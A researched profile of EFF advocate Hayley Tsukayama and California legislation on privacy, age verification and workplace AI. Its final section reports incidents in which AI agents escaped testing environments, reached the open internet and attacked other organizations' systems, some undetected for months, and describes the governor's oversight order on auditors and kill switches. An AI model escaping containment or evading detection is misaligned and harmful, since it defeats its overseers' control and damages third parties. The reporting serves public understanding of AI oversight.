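# Hayley Tsukayama: from Washington Post technology reporter to state legislative advocate at the Electronic Frontier Foundation

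## Her career, and how a state legislative advocate works

Hayley Tsukayama is Director of State Affairs at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US nonprofit that defends privacy, free expression and innovation in digital life. She advocates on state legislation, especially in California. From 2010 to 2018 she was a technology reporter at The Washington Post. At EFF she has campaigned on what companies may do with people's data and on the use of AI on workers and citizens. Since 2025 she has also campaigned on whether Congress should stop states from regulating AI.

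EFF was founded in 1990 and is based in San Francisco. In a briefing sheet on its California work, EFF (2025) describes a mix of lawsuits meant to set precedents, policy analysis, grassroots activism and software development. Its software includes Privacy Badger, a browser extension that blocks trackers. The group is funded by donations and is a 501(c)(3), the usual legal form of an American charity. Such a charity may lobby within limits but may not back candidates for office, so an EFF advocate cannot offer legislators campaign money. She can instead offer expertise, allies in other organizations, and EFF's supporters, whom the group can ask to write to their representatives.

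### Reporting for The Washington Post

Tsukayama earned a bachelor's degree in history at Vassar College and a master's in journalism at the University of Missouri, where she concentrated on public policy, according to the trade site Talking Biz News. She interned twice at her hometown paper, the Minneapolis Star Tribune. In 2010 she won a scholarship from the White House Correspondents' Association and joined the Post. She first covered technology policy there, according to *Hayley Tsukayama*, a speaker page that the Family Online Safety Institute posted while she worked at the paper. She then moved to consumer technology, covering new gadgets and the companies that make them.

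Her second beat overlapped with her first, since by 2017 a story about a television could also involve a regulator. In *These smart TVs were apparently spying on their owners*, Tsukayama (2017) reported that the television maker Vizio had settled a case with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and the attorney general of New Jersey. The agencies accused Vizio of using 11 million sets to record, second by second, what people watched, whether by cable, antenna, DVD or streaming device. They also said the company had linked those records to owners' sex, age and income and sold them to firms that target advertising. Vizio replied that it had never paired viewing data with data that identified individuals, and had used it only in aggregate to measure audiences. It settled without confirming or denying wrongdoing.

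According to the article, a federal court ordered Vizio to pay $1.5 million to the FTC and $1 million to New Jersey. Vizio agreed to pay $2.2 million of this, and the other $300,000 would fall due only if the company violated the order. The FTC's share reflected what Vizio had probably earned from the data, which comes to about 14 cents for each of the 11 million sets. Vizio also had to delete what it had collected before March 2016, display its data practices prominently and set up a program to check that its partners followed them.

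Eight months later Tsukayama covered Mattel's decision to cancel Aristotle, a smart hub for a child's bedroom, before its release. The Los Angeles Times reprinted the story as *Mattel scraps Aristotle, a kid-focused AI device* (2017). The device could switch on a night light for a crying baby and, years later, help the same child with homework, learning about the child along the way. Mattel cancelled it in the same week that advocates sent the company a petition with 15,000 signatures, and a week after two members of Congress wrote to ask how it would store children's data. Tsukayama reported two accounts of the decision without choosing between them. Mattel said that a new chief technology officer had reviewed the device and found that it did not fit the company's strategy, while one of the groups behind the petition claimed a victory.

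She also distinguished between two objections to the device. One was about data, and Mattel had partly answered it by promising strong encryption and no sale of information to advertisers. The other would have remained even if the data were perfectly safe. Jennifer Radesky, a pediatrician who had written guidelines on media for young children and had no part in the petition, worried about a gadget becoming "the most responsive household member to a crying child". Both articles are straight news reports that present other people's arguments, and neither calls for a new law.

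### The move to EFF

Tsukayama left the Post for EFF in 2018, a move Talking Biz News announced. In February 2025, Tsukayama (2025) wrote on the social network Bluesky that people sometimes ask whether she regrets leaving journalism. She answered that she missed many things about reporting and writing, but that the perk she missed most was a reviewer's access to Civilization, a series of strategy video games. She was mostly joking and did not explain why she left.

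EFF has explained why it hires reporters. When it introduced another recruit, Kate Tummarello, who had covered Congress for Politico and other outlets, it said its staff included many former journalists, who know how to explain rights to the public. It also described its own work as similar to journalism: "we fight to free information and then we write about it."

Drawing on her time on Capitol Hill, Tummarello added that legislators weigh pressure from party leaders, committee leaders, colleagues, voters and local businesses as well as donors, so an advocate who wants a vote has to change the balance of those pressures. She also found that politicians tend to lump digital rights groups in with the technology industry. Both points apply in state capitols too. The second is awkward for EFF because it and the industry sometimes do agree. Technology companies backed the warrant law that EFF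 sponsored in California in 2015. But EFF and its allies spent 2019 fighting off business attempts to weaken the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), the state's main consumer data privacy law, before it took effect.

Dated copies of EFF's staff page, *Hayley Tsukayama*, show roughly when Tsukayama was promoted. She was a legislative activist in February 2021 and a senior legislative activist by June 2022. By June 2024 she was recruiting for a legislative activist post, the title she had started with. EFF's page listed her as associate director of legislative activism in August 2025, and her Bluesky profile listed her as Director of State Affairs by that November. The Center for Assurance Research and Engineering's *Hayley Tsukayama*, a speaker page at George Mason University, still listed her as an associate director in June 2026, and Wisconsin Public Radio's *Hayley Tsukayama* still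 lists her as a legislative activist.

Her latest promotion changed her title but not her listed duties, which EFF's page *Hayley Tsukayama* described in the same words in April 2026 as in August 2025. She works with EFF's legislative team on its positions on state bills and on how it explains those positions to the public. She also works with community groups, other advocates and lawmakers across the country on health privacy, surveillance and the right to repair (people's freedom to fix the devices they own). She advocates for state and national consumer privacy laws, and holds the CIPP/US, a professional certificate in US privacy law from the International Association of Privacy Professionals.

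### How a California bill becomes law

California's Legislature has two houses, an Assembly of 80 members and a Senate of 40. Only a legislator can introduce a bill, and its number starts with A.B. or S.B. for the house where it begins. Committees on its subject hear it first. If it would cost the state money, an appropriations committee considers it too, and then the full house votes. The second house goes through the same steps, and if it amends the bill, the first house must agree to the changes. The governor can then sign or veto the bill; if the governor does neither in time, it becomes law without a signature. Two-thirds of each house can override a veto, but legislators almost never do.

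All this happens within a two-year session, which opens in December of even-numbered years. A bill that stalls in the first year can resume in the second if it clears its first house by the end of January. A bill that is unfinished when the session ends dies, and its author has to start again with a new one.

The legislative calendar gives a second chance both to bills an advocate supports and to bills she thought she had stopped. A fight over one bill can last more than a year. A lobbyist for EFF spoke on A.B. 412, which concerns copyright and the training of generative AI, before a judiciary committee in May 2025. Thirteen months later, EFF was still fighting the bill in its *A.B. 412 Opposition Letter June 2026* (2026), addressed to the Senate's privacy committee.

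### What the advocate does

California legislators introduce more than 2,000 bills in a typical year, and an organization the size of EFF can work seriously on only a few dozen, so it starts choosing early. EFF's January 2025 briefing sheet, which lists Tsukayama as its contact, sets out the group's goals for the year. EFF hoped to stop data brokers, companies that collect and sell data about people they have no direct relationship with, from trading in location data from phone apps. It was also concerned that the state's Information Practices Act of 1977 does not protect people from the ways local agencies collect and share their data. Finally, it wanted to protect the CCPA from attempts to weaken it, while asking for better enforcement and new limits on what businesses collect.

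In California, an outside group that wants a law can sponsor a bill, which means proposing it and promoting it. The legislator who introduces the bill is called its author, whereas in Congress that member is called the sponsor. A California sponsor often helps draft the text and find witnesses. The sponsor of A.B. 1159, a bill on student data, was Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, another privacy nonprofit. The bill's author, Dawn Addis, brought a lobbyist for the group to testify at one hearing, according to a transcript from CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom that covers state government.

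The best-known California bill that EFF has sponsored, the California Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 2015, predates Tsukayama's arrival. It requires state law enforcement to get a warrant before obtaining electronic information about a person's communications, movements and contacts. EFF sponsored it with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Northern California and the state's newspaper publishers' association. Such a coalition helps with the problem Tummarello described, because a legislator who ignores a digital rights group may still listen to the local paper.

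EFF usually takes positions on bills that someone else came up with. It typically sends a letter to the committee that will hear the bill, explaining why it supports or opposes the text and sometimes which amendments would change its position. CalMatters' *Electronic Frontier Foundation*, a database page on the group's record in Sacramento, shows four positions in support and six against among the first ten listed. That is a small sample, and the database keeps only the last recorded position on each bill, so it can omit an earlier position that changed with an amendment. Still, it suggests that stopping or changing bills is at least as much of the job as passing them.

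Letters matter partly because hearings leave so little time to speak. At an Assembly privacy committee hearing in April 2023, the chair, Jesse Gabriel, allowed each side two witnesses, with three minutes each, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2023). Everyone else in favor of a bill could give only a name, an affiliation and a position. Two years later, the next chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, kept the two-witness limit but cut their time to two minutes each, CalMatters recorded. She said the committee also took written testimony through an online portal, and that "we do look at" it.

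The person who speaks for EFF at a hearing is often a professional lobbyist. In CalMatters' ten latest entries for EFF's appearances, from April 29 to June 17, 2025, Becca Cramer Mowder spoke seven times, Danielle Kando-Kaiser twice and Valerie Small Navarro once. Cramer Mowder was also the witness for Privacy Rights Clearinghouse on the student data bill, so allied groups can share a lobbyist. Tsukayama does not appear in those ten entries, which fits her job description's emphasis on working out positions, explaining them and building alliances.

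When a vote is close or a bill reaches the governor's desk, EFF sends its supporters an alert that explains the bill and asks them to contact the official who will decide. EFF's *Tell Congress* opposes a federal bill that would make every AI chatbot verify its users' ages. In 2025 a similar alert asked Californians to press Governor Gavin Newsom on A.B. 566, a consumer privacy bill that EFF had backed throughout the session. Once a bill reaches the governor, its text is settled, and an advocate can influence only whether the governor signs or vetoes it.

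An advocate's work on a bill can continue after it is signed. EFF opposed the California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act in the Legislature on free speech grounds, but it became law in 2022. A federal court blocked it the next year, ruling that it probably violated the First Amendment, and EFF filed a brief defending that ruling. A good law can also go unenforced. Since 2015, California has barred its agencies from sharing data from automated license plate readers with agencies outside the state, but the Marin County sheriff was sending such data to federal immigration authorities. EFF and the state's ACLU affiliates sued in 2021, and the sheriff agreed in a settlement to stop.

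### Speaking in public

EFF issues letters and alerts in its own name, and several people may have worked on each one, so they express the organization's views. Tsukayama writes and speaks under her own name on EFF's blog and in public appearances. In September 2020, Legal Talk Network (2020) had her on its podcast *Legal Talk Today* to explain COVID-19 contact tracing programs, which tell people that they have been near someone who tested positive, and what listeners should worry about in them. On July 30, 2024, NOVA, the public television science series, invited her to answer questions on Reddit's r/askscience forum.

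In January 2025, the trade publication Privacy Daily interviewed Tsukayama and several other privacy experts about new privacy laws in five states. A week later, she was scheduled to join a live stream about the Supreme Court's hearing of a case on age verification laws, which require websites to check users' ages before letting them in. That October, she wrote that she was "ever so briefly, back in the consumer tip-writing game" as part of an EFF series of daily privacy tips.

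## Campaigns for consumer data privacy in California and other states

Most of Tsukayama's privacy work in California builds on the CCPA, which the Legislature passed in 2018 and voters strengthened in 2020. The law lets people ask a business what data it has collected about them, have that data deleted, stop its sale and limit how the business uses sensitive information, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 690 (Caballero)* (2026), a staff analysis of a later bill. A business may sell an adult's data until that person opts out, but it must get consent before selling the data of anyone under 16.

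EFF wants a stricter rule for everyone, under which companies would ask before collecting data and collect no more than they need. In *Trends to Watch in the California Legislature*, Tsukayama (2025) wrote that managing one's own privacy "can be a hard job" and that EFF wants laws that make it easier.

Business groups answer that asking for consent protects people less than it seems to. The Alliance for Legal Fairness, a business coalition, told the Assembly committee that the Legislature had considered Europe's consent rule and declined to adopt it. The coalition quoted Alastair Mactaggart, who sponsored the CCPA, as calling the choice to consent "a false one" because most people would click "I agree". That is a fair objection to consent banners, but it is also a reason to limit what companies collect, since such limits protect people who never read the banner.

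EFF also wants privacy laws to include a private right of action, which lets individuals sue over a violation instead of relying on a government agency. Under the CCPA, people can sue only over certain data breaches. A 2008 Illinois law on biometric data, such as fingerprints and face scans, goes further. It requires companies to get written consent before collecting the data and lets people sue those that don't. *Trends in biometric information regulation in the USA*, an essay Tsukayama wrote for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, covers the precedents, arguments and prospects for biometric legislation in American cities and states.

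Texas's privacy law does not let individuals sue, so it depends on the state attorney general's willingness to enforce it. In January 2025 the attorney general sued the insurer Allstate under the law, accusing it of secretly collecting drivers' location data through phone apps. Tsukayama welcomed the suit on EFF's blog and urged other states to enforce their own privacy laws.

### Data brokers and browser signals

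Opting out of data brokers is hard because most people do not know which brokers have their data. The Delete Act of 2023 (S.B. 362), by Senator Josh Becker, added a delete button to California's data broker registry that sends one request to every registered broker. It also required brokers to report more about what they collect and strengthened the state's ability to enforce that requirement. EFF supported the bill but did not lead the campaign. In its review of the year, EFF credited a coalition led by Privacy Rights Clearinghouse and Californians for Consumer Privacy, and said that Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill despite "serious pushback from advertisers".

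The advertisers and brokers tried again in 2024, before the button existed, by backing S.B. 1076. They argued that the Delete Act was too burdensome and would make it impossible for consumers to exercise their privacy rights. EFF replied that the bill would open loopholes for brokers and help fraudsters misuse personal data, though it did not explain how. EFF and its allies stopped the bill, and the Legislature has since tightened the rules. A 2025 law, S.B. 361, requires brokers to undergo independent audits every three years from 2028 (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025, *California Tech Legislation Roundup*).

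Two more changes followed in 2026, according to the law firm WilmerHale's summary of the session, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Brokers must now check for new deletion requests every 30 days instead of every 45. The CCPA's right to delete had covered only data a business collected directly from a consumer, and S.B. 923 extends it to data about that consumer from other sources.

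A.B. 566 applies the same idea to web browsing. An opt-out signal is a browser setting that sends every site a person visits an instruction not to sell or share that person's data. By 2024 about a dozen states, including California, required businesses to honor such signals, but none required browsers to offer them. EFF backed a bill to change that, A.B. 3048, but Newsom vetoed it. He said that no major mobile operating system had such an option and that it was "best if design questions are first addressed by developers, rather than by regulators" (quoted in EFF, 2024). EFF answered that consumers could not wait for companies to volunteer.

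Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal carried the proposal again in 2025 as A.B. 566. EFF supported it again, advertising trade groups and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, and this time Newsom signed it. From January 1, 2027, browsers must give users a way to opt out of the sale and sharing of their data on every site at once. CalMatters (2025) reported that experts expect the setting to help consumers across the country, presumably because a browser maker has little reason to build a separate version for California. The law makes an existing right much easier to use, which is the kind of improvement Tsukayama asked for, but it does not change what businesses may do by default.

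### Website trackers and the wiretapping law

The fight over S.B. 690 concerned the California Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967, which makes it a crime to tap or record private communications without the consent of everyone involved. The law also lets an injured person sue, without proving any damages, for $5,000 per violation or three times the actual damages, whichever is greater. Courts have long applied it to the internet, where it now affects advertising.

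Many websites contain software from an advertising company, often a pixel, a tiny invisible image that sends information about the visitor when the page loads. The advertising company puts that information into a request for bids on the ad space. The highest bidder shows its ad, but every bidder receives the data. The Assembly committee's staff noted that data brokers often pose as ad buyers to collect it.

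Plaintiffs' lawyers found a provision, passed by the Legislature in 2015, that seemed to cover this. It restricted pen registers, devices that record whom a phone line contacts but not what anyone says. The lawyers argued that a tracker that logs a visitor's internet address is also a pen register. Federal courts almost always agreed that the provision applies to websites, while state courts mostly disagreed.

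Businesses have a strong case against these suits. According to the Alliance for Legal Fairness, which sponsored S.B. 690, the number of suits rose from about 600 in early 2025 to 4,000 about 18 months later, and tens of thousands of other organizations received letters demanding money. The coalition described a Los Angeles lawyer who pursued about 40 plumbing and heating companies around Sacramento, with another lawyer as the plaintiff in every case. Neither lawyer had been a customer of the companies. It also cited an analysis of 64 class actions over health care websites, in which lawyers' fees averaged more than $2 million a case and class members received an average of $17.67 each. The coalition is an interested party, but the committee's staff accepted its main point and called the pen register provision "a poster child for abusive lawsuits". *How Silicon Valley used Main Street's outrage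 against California privacy law* (Ortiz, 2026) includes the case of Gytahnna Loffgren, whose family's small solar installation company faced a suit for more than $35,000 over its website.

Senator Anna Caballero's original bill exempted any "commercial business purpose" from the 1967 law's rules on wiretapping and recording confidential conversations, as well as from the rules on pen registers. The CCPA defines business purposes to include analytics, advertising and research. On EFF's blog, Tsukayama called the bill by EFF's name for it, the Corporate Coverup Act, and wrote that it would have "gutted" the wiretapping law.

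A lawsuit against Meta by users of Flo, an app that tracks menstrual cycles and pregnancy, shows what was at stake. Flo had promised to keep their health information private but passed it to Meta through Meta's software. A jury found that Meta had intentionally eavesdropped on or recorded confidential communications. The committee's staff later partly agreed with EFF, writing that the exemption was "too blunt" and could shield genuine privacy violations.

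EFF and its partners stopped SB 690 in 2025 by delaying it. The Assembly held the bill over to the session's second year after opponents objected that companies could tie almost anything to a business purpose, according to the law firm Troutman (2026). Rijo (2026), in *California lawmakers pass SB 690, cutting CIPA tracking lawsuits*, found no votes against the bill in any committee or on either floor, and the Senate had passed the original version 35–0.

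In July 2026 Caballero agreed to drop the exemption and limit the bill to pen registers. On August 28 the Assembly passed the new version 66–0 and the Senate passed it 40–0. Newsom signed it on September 30. From January 1, 2027, only the attorney general can sue a private business under the 1967 law over pen register violations on websites and apps. The change also applies to pending claims in suits filed up to two years before that date. WilmerHale's *CIPA Reform Signed Into Law* (2026) stresses that the conduct is still illegal and that individuals can still sue over wiretapping and secret recording.

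EFF's side therefore kept the core of the law but lost a private right of action. Whether that loss matters depends on whether the attorney general will enforce the law. Privacy groups, including the ACLU and the National Consumer Law Center, objected that the office lacks the resources and that the retroactive clause could defeat major cases against large technology companies, Ortiz reported. Meta, Amazon, Google and X had backed the bill. The committee's staff thought that people could still sue over secret surveillance under other laws. But the Alliance for Legal Fairness itself had written that the attorney general "has never" enforced the 1967 law online. If that continues, nobody will enforce the pen register rule against websites.

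The change has not ended lawsuits over ordinary website tools either. Pan, Kiefer and Landis (2026), in *Newsom Signs SB 690 as Privacy Plaintiffs Shift to New Theories*, describe lawyers turning to the wiretapping provision, to federal law and to claims that cookie banners deceive users by ignoring their choices. The wiretapping claims are harder to bring because a plaintiff has to show that someone intercepted the contents of a communication in transit. The Legislature may amend that provision next. Newsom called other parts of the 1967 law "susceptible to abuse" in his signing message, and legislators could return to the exemptions that Caballero dropped.

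### Data in the hands of cities and counties

Neither the CCPA, which covers only businesses, nor the Information Practices Act of 1977, which covers only state agencies, applies to local agencies. EFF made closing this gap a priority after 2024, when Newsom signed a bill that let many agencies, including county ones, share personal information with the state's Department of Social Services regardless of state privacy law.

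A.B. 1337, a bill by Assemblymember Chris Ward that EFF sponsored with the local group Oakland Privacy, would have closed the gap by extending the 1977 law to local agencies. It would also have widened the law's definition of personal information to include data such as location, biometric and genetic data, and barred agencies from using data for a purpose other than the one they collected it for, unless the law authorized the new use. In their letter of support, the sponsors argued that the federal government was turning the data it held against immigrants, transgender people and women seeking abortions, so all of California's agencies needed the same baseline of privacy. A union that backed the bill pointed out that state law protects information held in a state office but not the same information held in a county office.

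The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1337 (Ward)* (2025), a staff analysis, lists 37 opponents of the bill, including the League of California Cities, county governments, hospital associations and the University of California. Their most concrete objection was to its limits on data sharing. Existing law lets agencies share data for a use "compatible with" the purpose for which they collected it, whereas the bill required that the sharing further that purpose. Local officials said the new test was vague and would hamper efforts to connect poor families with several services at once. It is unclear whether the test would have allowed a food assistance office to tell a clinic about an eligible family. Cost was a likely obstacle too, since Newsom had vetoed a similar update of the 1977 law in 2022, partly because state agencies would have had to spend tens of millions of dollars on it.

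The Assembly passed A.B. 1337 by 64–0, but it stalled in the Senate Judiciary Committee in July 2025. *Information Practices Act of 1977*, a page on the bill tracker PRIA, records a 6–2 vote in favor on the day of the hearing. A California committee can pass a bill only with a majority of all its members, including those who do not vote, so six votes were probably too few.

Tsukayama wrote that December that EFF would bring the bill back "with a renewed sense of urgency". Ward offered concessions in June 2026. The new text delayed the start until 2028 and added exceptions for property records, social safety net programs and medical information, according to CalMatters' *AB 1337*. It also required agencies to send people privacy notices every three years instead of every year. These changes addressed several of the local agencies' complaints, but on June 25 Ward cancelled the bill's final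 committee hearing, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1337* (2026). The two-year session closed on August 31, so the cancellation almost certainly ended the bill.

### Age verification and A.B. 1709

EFF's opposition to age verification also rests largely on privacy. A website cannot identify underage visitors without checking everyone, so a rule meant for children also requires adults to prove their age. Tsukayama called the spread of such proposals in California a "troubling years-long trend" and offered to work with lawmakers on a better solution.

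A.B. 1709 tested that argument in 2026. It bans addictive features on covered platforms for users under 16 and creates a commission on online safety, according to WilmerHale. But in *Governor Newsom Signs Student-Backed Digital Literacy Bills Alongside Misguided Bans*, a post on EFF's blog, Liu and Alajaji (2026) called it "a functional ban" on social media for people under 16. The two descriptions are compatible if platforms find it easier to exclude young users than to build them a version without those features.

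The law lets companies choose how to check ages. Tom's Hardware's *EFF asks California governor to veto bill* reported that EFF, in an open letter urging a veto, predicted many companies would ask for government IDs or face scans. Social media companies would then have even more data about their users, and hackers would have more to steal. EFF also objected that the bill was too broad, infringed free speech and rested on uncertain science. Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026, in a package of 12 bills on children's safety online. EFF had supported two of the others, which require schools to teach digital literacy.

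Supporters of such laws point first to teenagers' mental health. A separate California law requires social media platforms, beginning in 2027, to warn users that the Surgeon General associates social media with "significant mental health harms" and that it "has not been proven safe for young users". Supporters of age limits argue that platforms design their feeds to hold attention, that children are less able than adults to resist, and that a platform can protect children only if it knows who they are. If a site only asks for a birth date, some children will give a false one. As EFF's point about the science implies, an association does not prove that social media causes the harm, but supporters can reply that parents should not have to wait for proof.

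The free speech argument has also weakened somewhat. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. But that ruling concerned material that states may keep from minors, and most of what teenagers read and post on social media is lawful for them.

California has also tried a method that collects less data. Under A.B. 1043, a 2025 law, people enter an age when they set up a device, and apps receive only the user's age range, which is one of four. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji note that nobody has to upload an ID. The method is less accurate, however, because a child can enter a false age on a phone as easily as on a website.

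EFF's alternative is a strong privacy law for people of all ages. In its 2023 review, EFF called the mass collection of personal data "the root cause of many problems online". If companies could not build detailed profiles of anyone, they would have less data for targeting children, and no one would need to prove their age. Such a law would reduce harms that depend on data, such as targeted advertising and feeds that adapt to a child's weaknesses. It would do less about bullying and endless feeds, which are among the harms that worry parents most.

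### Health data and the right to repair

EFF's health privacy work has concentrated on keeping records of abortion and gender-affirming care away from states that restrict them. It supported two laws that Newsom signed in 2025. S.B. 497 bars the disclosure of medical information about gender-affirming care in response to another state's law against such care, and A.B. 82 lets patients and staff keep their addresses out of public records. A third law that year, A.B. 45, prohibits companies from collecting the location of people at family planning centers except as needed to serve them. It includes a limited private right of action, which is uncommon among California's recent privacy laws.

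Some of EFF's clearest wins have been right-to-repair laws. California's S.B. 244, which passed in 2023 after a campaign led by the California Public Interest Research Group, requires makers of electronics and appliances to supply parts, tools and manuals to owners and independent shops. They must do so for three years for products that cost $50 to $99.99 and seven years for those that cost $100 or more. The law exempts video game consoles. Washington State passed two right-to-repair laws in 2025, one for consumer electronics and one for wheelchairs.

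## Rules for AI at work and in government

Besides privacy laws that limit what companies collect about people, EFF wants limits on how employers, landlords and government agencies use that data to make decisions, especially when software makes them. An automated decision system (ADS) is software, often using AI, that makes or assists decisions about people, such as hiring or firing. EFF's main campaign on these systems in California has been for Senator Jerry McNerney's No Robo Bosses Act. Governor Newsom vetoed the first version, S.B. 7, in 2025 and signed a narrower one, S.B. 947, in 2026.

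### What S.B. 7 required

The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored S.B. 7, and EFF joined dozens of labor, digital rights and other groups in asking Newsom to sign it. In a September 2025 blog post, EFF described employers using AI to judge job candidates' body language and tone of voice, to predict which workers were organizing a union or planning to quit, and to choose whom to fire. EFF also said these tools often discriminate by gender, race and other protected traits, but gave no figures.

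The bill applied to private and government employers and covered contractors as well as employees. It governed decisions about hiring, pay, hours, duties, promotion, discipline and dismissal, whether software made them or only helped a person make them. Including contractors mattered especially to companies like Uber and Lyft, which use software to assign trips to drivers they treat as contractors.

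Under S.B. 7, an employer had to notify job applicants and workers before using an ADS to make decisions about them. The notice had to be a separate document in plain language. For current workers, it also had to cover which kinds of decisions the system affected, what information it used and how it reached its results, including whether it weighted some factors more than others. The employer could not use the system for undisclosed purposes.

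The rules were stricter for firing and discipline. Suppose a delivery company's software recommends dismissing a driver whose customer ratings have fallen. The company could not act on that recommendation alone. To rely mainly on it, the company would first need a person to review it along with other relevant information, and would have to tell the driver that it had used an ADS. Customer ratings could not be the only or main input. The driver could also get a copy of their data from the past year that the company might have used.

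S.B. 7 also required employers to keep an up-to-date list of every ADS they used. It barred them from using an ADS to infer a worker's race, religion or other protected status, or to target workers for exercising their rights. It allowed cities and counties to pass stricter rules.

Most of these provisions exist because people cannot challenge a decision without knowing how an employer made it. In 2023, for example, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission settled a case in which it had accused iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, of programming its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One applicant found out by applying twice with different birth dates and getting an interview only with the later date. The company agreed to pay $365,000, to be shared among more than 200 rejected applicants. Ordinary age discrimination law was enough to win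 them compensation, but only because one of them had tested the software.

### The veto and the narrower law

Newsom vetoed S.B. 7 in October 2025. In her review of the session for EFF, Tsukayama wrote that he did so in response to concerns from companies including Uber and Lyft. The California Chamber of Commerce had also opposed the bill. In his veto message, Newsom accepted that an unregulated ADS can harm workers, but objected that the bill would require notices about even innocuous tools and restrict employers too broadly. The California Privacy Protection Agency, which enforces the CCPA, had issued new regulations that partly overlapped with the bill, and Newsom wanted to see first how well they worked.

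His point about notices is reasonable. Many ordinary programs help with decisions about hours or duties, and workers who get a notice about each one may stop reading them, much as people click through consent banners. But the objection applies much less to human review before a dismissal, because dismissals are rare and serious for the worker.

S.B. 947 keeps that part of the bill. According to the California Senate's *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours*, employers may not use an AI system as the sole basis for firing or disciplining an employee. If the system was the main evaluator, a person must review and corroborate the decision. Employees have a right to know whether AI was used in the decision and can ask to see the data behind it.

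That description covers only firing and discipline, so S.B. 7's rules on hiring, pay, hours and promotion appear to be gone, as does the advance notice to job applicants. Applicants may have the hardest time detecting discrimination, because they usually hear nothing more after a rejection, while a fired worker can at least ask why. The new act would not have helped the people iTutorGroup's software rejected.

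The act also leaves employers some room to evade it. A company can claim that its software was only one factor among several, which would exempt it from the duty to review. And a busy manager may approve whatever the software recommends. The requirement to corroborate the decision could prevent such automatic approval if it means finding independent evidence, but a regulator or court would have to interpret it that way.

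Employers opposed the narrower bill as well. The California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) objected that S.B. 947 regulates "low-risk applications" of these systems and burdens employers with compliance costs and legal risk. Losing a job is serious for the worker, but the software behind a dismissal can be as simple as a program that counts late arrivals, and an employer may reasonably wonder why counting them by computer should bring extra duties.

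Newsom signed a companion bill, Assemblymember Isaac Bryan's A.B. 1883, which restricts workplace surveillance. According to the California Farm Bureau, the bill limits tools that monitor workers' productivity or their access to a worksite, which the bureau described as safety and management tools. Its objection is strongest for safety, because a record of who is on a site can help in an emergency, and an employer worried about lawsuits might give up a useful system. But the same record can also show who met with whom before a union vote.

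The state's Labor Commissioner enforces A.B. 1883, and employees can also sue under it. EFF has long asked for privacy laws to include such a private right of action. The Legislature gave workers this new right to sue over surveillance in the same week that it passed S.B. 690, which took away website visitors' right to sue over pen register violations. S.B. 690 passed unanimously, but the workplace bills passed on party-line votes, 28–9 in the Senate for A.B. 1883 and 53–14 in the Assembly for S.B. 947.

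Unions deserve most of the credit for both laws. In *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento*, on EFF's blog, Alajaji (2026) celebrated them as wins that EFF's "labor partners" had championed. They were among nearly 100 bills EFF monitored over the two-year session. Tsukayama had written in her 2025 review that EFF expected to keep working with labor on workplace AI after the veto.

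### Police reports and copyright

EFF has made the same argument for disclosure when police use AI. S.B. 524, a 2025 law by Senator Jesse Arreguín that EFF supported, requires law enforcement agencies to disclose when an officer has used AI to write a police report. Axon's Draft One, the best-known product of this kind, drafts a report from an officer's body camera audio, and the officer then edits and signs it.

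A police report can influence whether prosecutors bring charges, and a defense lawyer may question the officer about it at trial months later. If the report contains an error, it matters whether the officer misremembered the event or the software transcribed the audio incorrectly. S.B. 524 also requires agencies to keep the AI's first draft for as long as they keep the final report, so that a lawyer can compare the two. The law does not ban police from using these tools or set an accuracy standard for them.

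EFF's blog post on S.B. 7 called for going further, since many other powerful institutions use automated decisions. A state law on employers doesn't affect landlords' use of them to choose tenants or insurers' use of them to decide who gets health care. It also doesn't affect the federal agency Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which uses them to decide which people must wear or carry electronic location monitors.

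But EFF does not support every bill that would make AI more transparent. A.B. 412, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would require developers of generative AI to document the copyrighted works they train on and to tell copyright owners who ask whether their works were used. Writing for EFF in 2025, Joe Mullin argued that the bill would protect the largest technology companies from competition, because they could easily afford the record-keeping and small developers could not manage it.

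Supporters of A.B. 412 can make almost the same argument that EFF makes for workers. An illustrator who does not know that a company copied her drawings cannot sue or ask for payment, just as an applicant who does not know about a hiring algorithm cannot challenge it. EFF's concern for small developers also resembles the employers' complaint about compliance costs under S.B. 7, which did not persuade EFF.

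One can reasonably distinguish the two because disclosure is much more burdensome under A.B. 412. An employer can easily find out what software it uses to fire people, but a developer that trains a model on billions of web pages often cannot tell who owns the text and images on them, and no complete public database would let it check. Whether the burden is too great depends on how far the developer must go to identify owners, and on how much weight one gives to artists' interests compared with those of new AI companies.

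### Newsom's order on AI oversight

In September 2026 the debate in California turned to much larger dangers. Kuang (2026) reported in the CalMatters article *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of testing environments, reached the open internet and attacked other organizations' websites and systems. A researcher had also resigned from Anthropic, warning that the technology could "kill all humans", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development.

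Newsom responded on September 18 with an executive order. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites those incidents, some of which went undetected for months, as well as apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI. The order itself places no new duties on AI companies. It told two state agencies to report by November 16 on whether four changes to state law would be technically feasible and effective:

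- Large developers would have to host outside auditors in their labs. These auditors would come from independent verification organizations, bodies that the state approves to assess AI for safety.
- Those organizations would check the safety plans, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers must already file.
- Developers would have to build a "kill switch" for their most advanced models, and an outside organization would regularly confirm that it worked.
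- Developers would have to report more kinds of incidents in which they lose control of a model, including the kinds that had recently come to light.

The order also set deadlines for putting two newly signed laws into effect. S.B. 813, another of McNerney's bills, creates the approval process for independent verification organizations, and the state must publish its criteria by May 1, 2027. Bauer-Kahan's A.B. 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, due by December 1, 2027.

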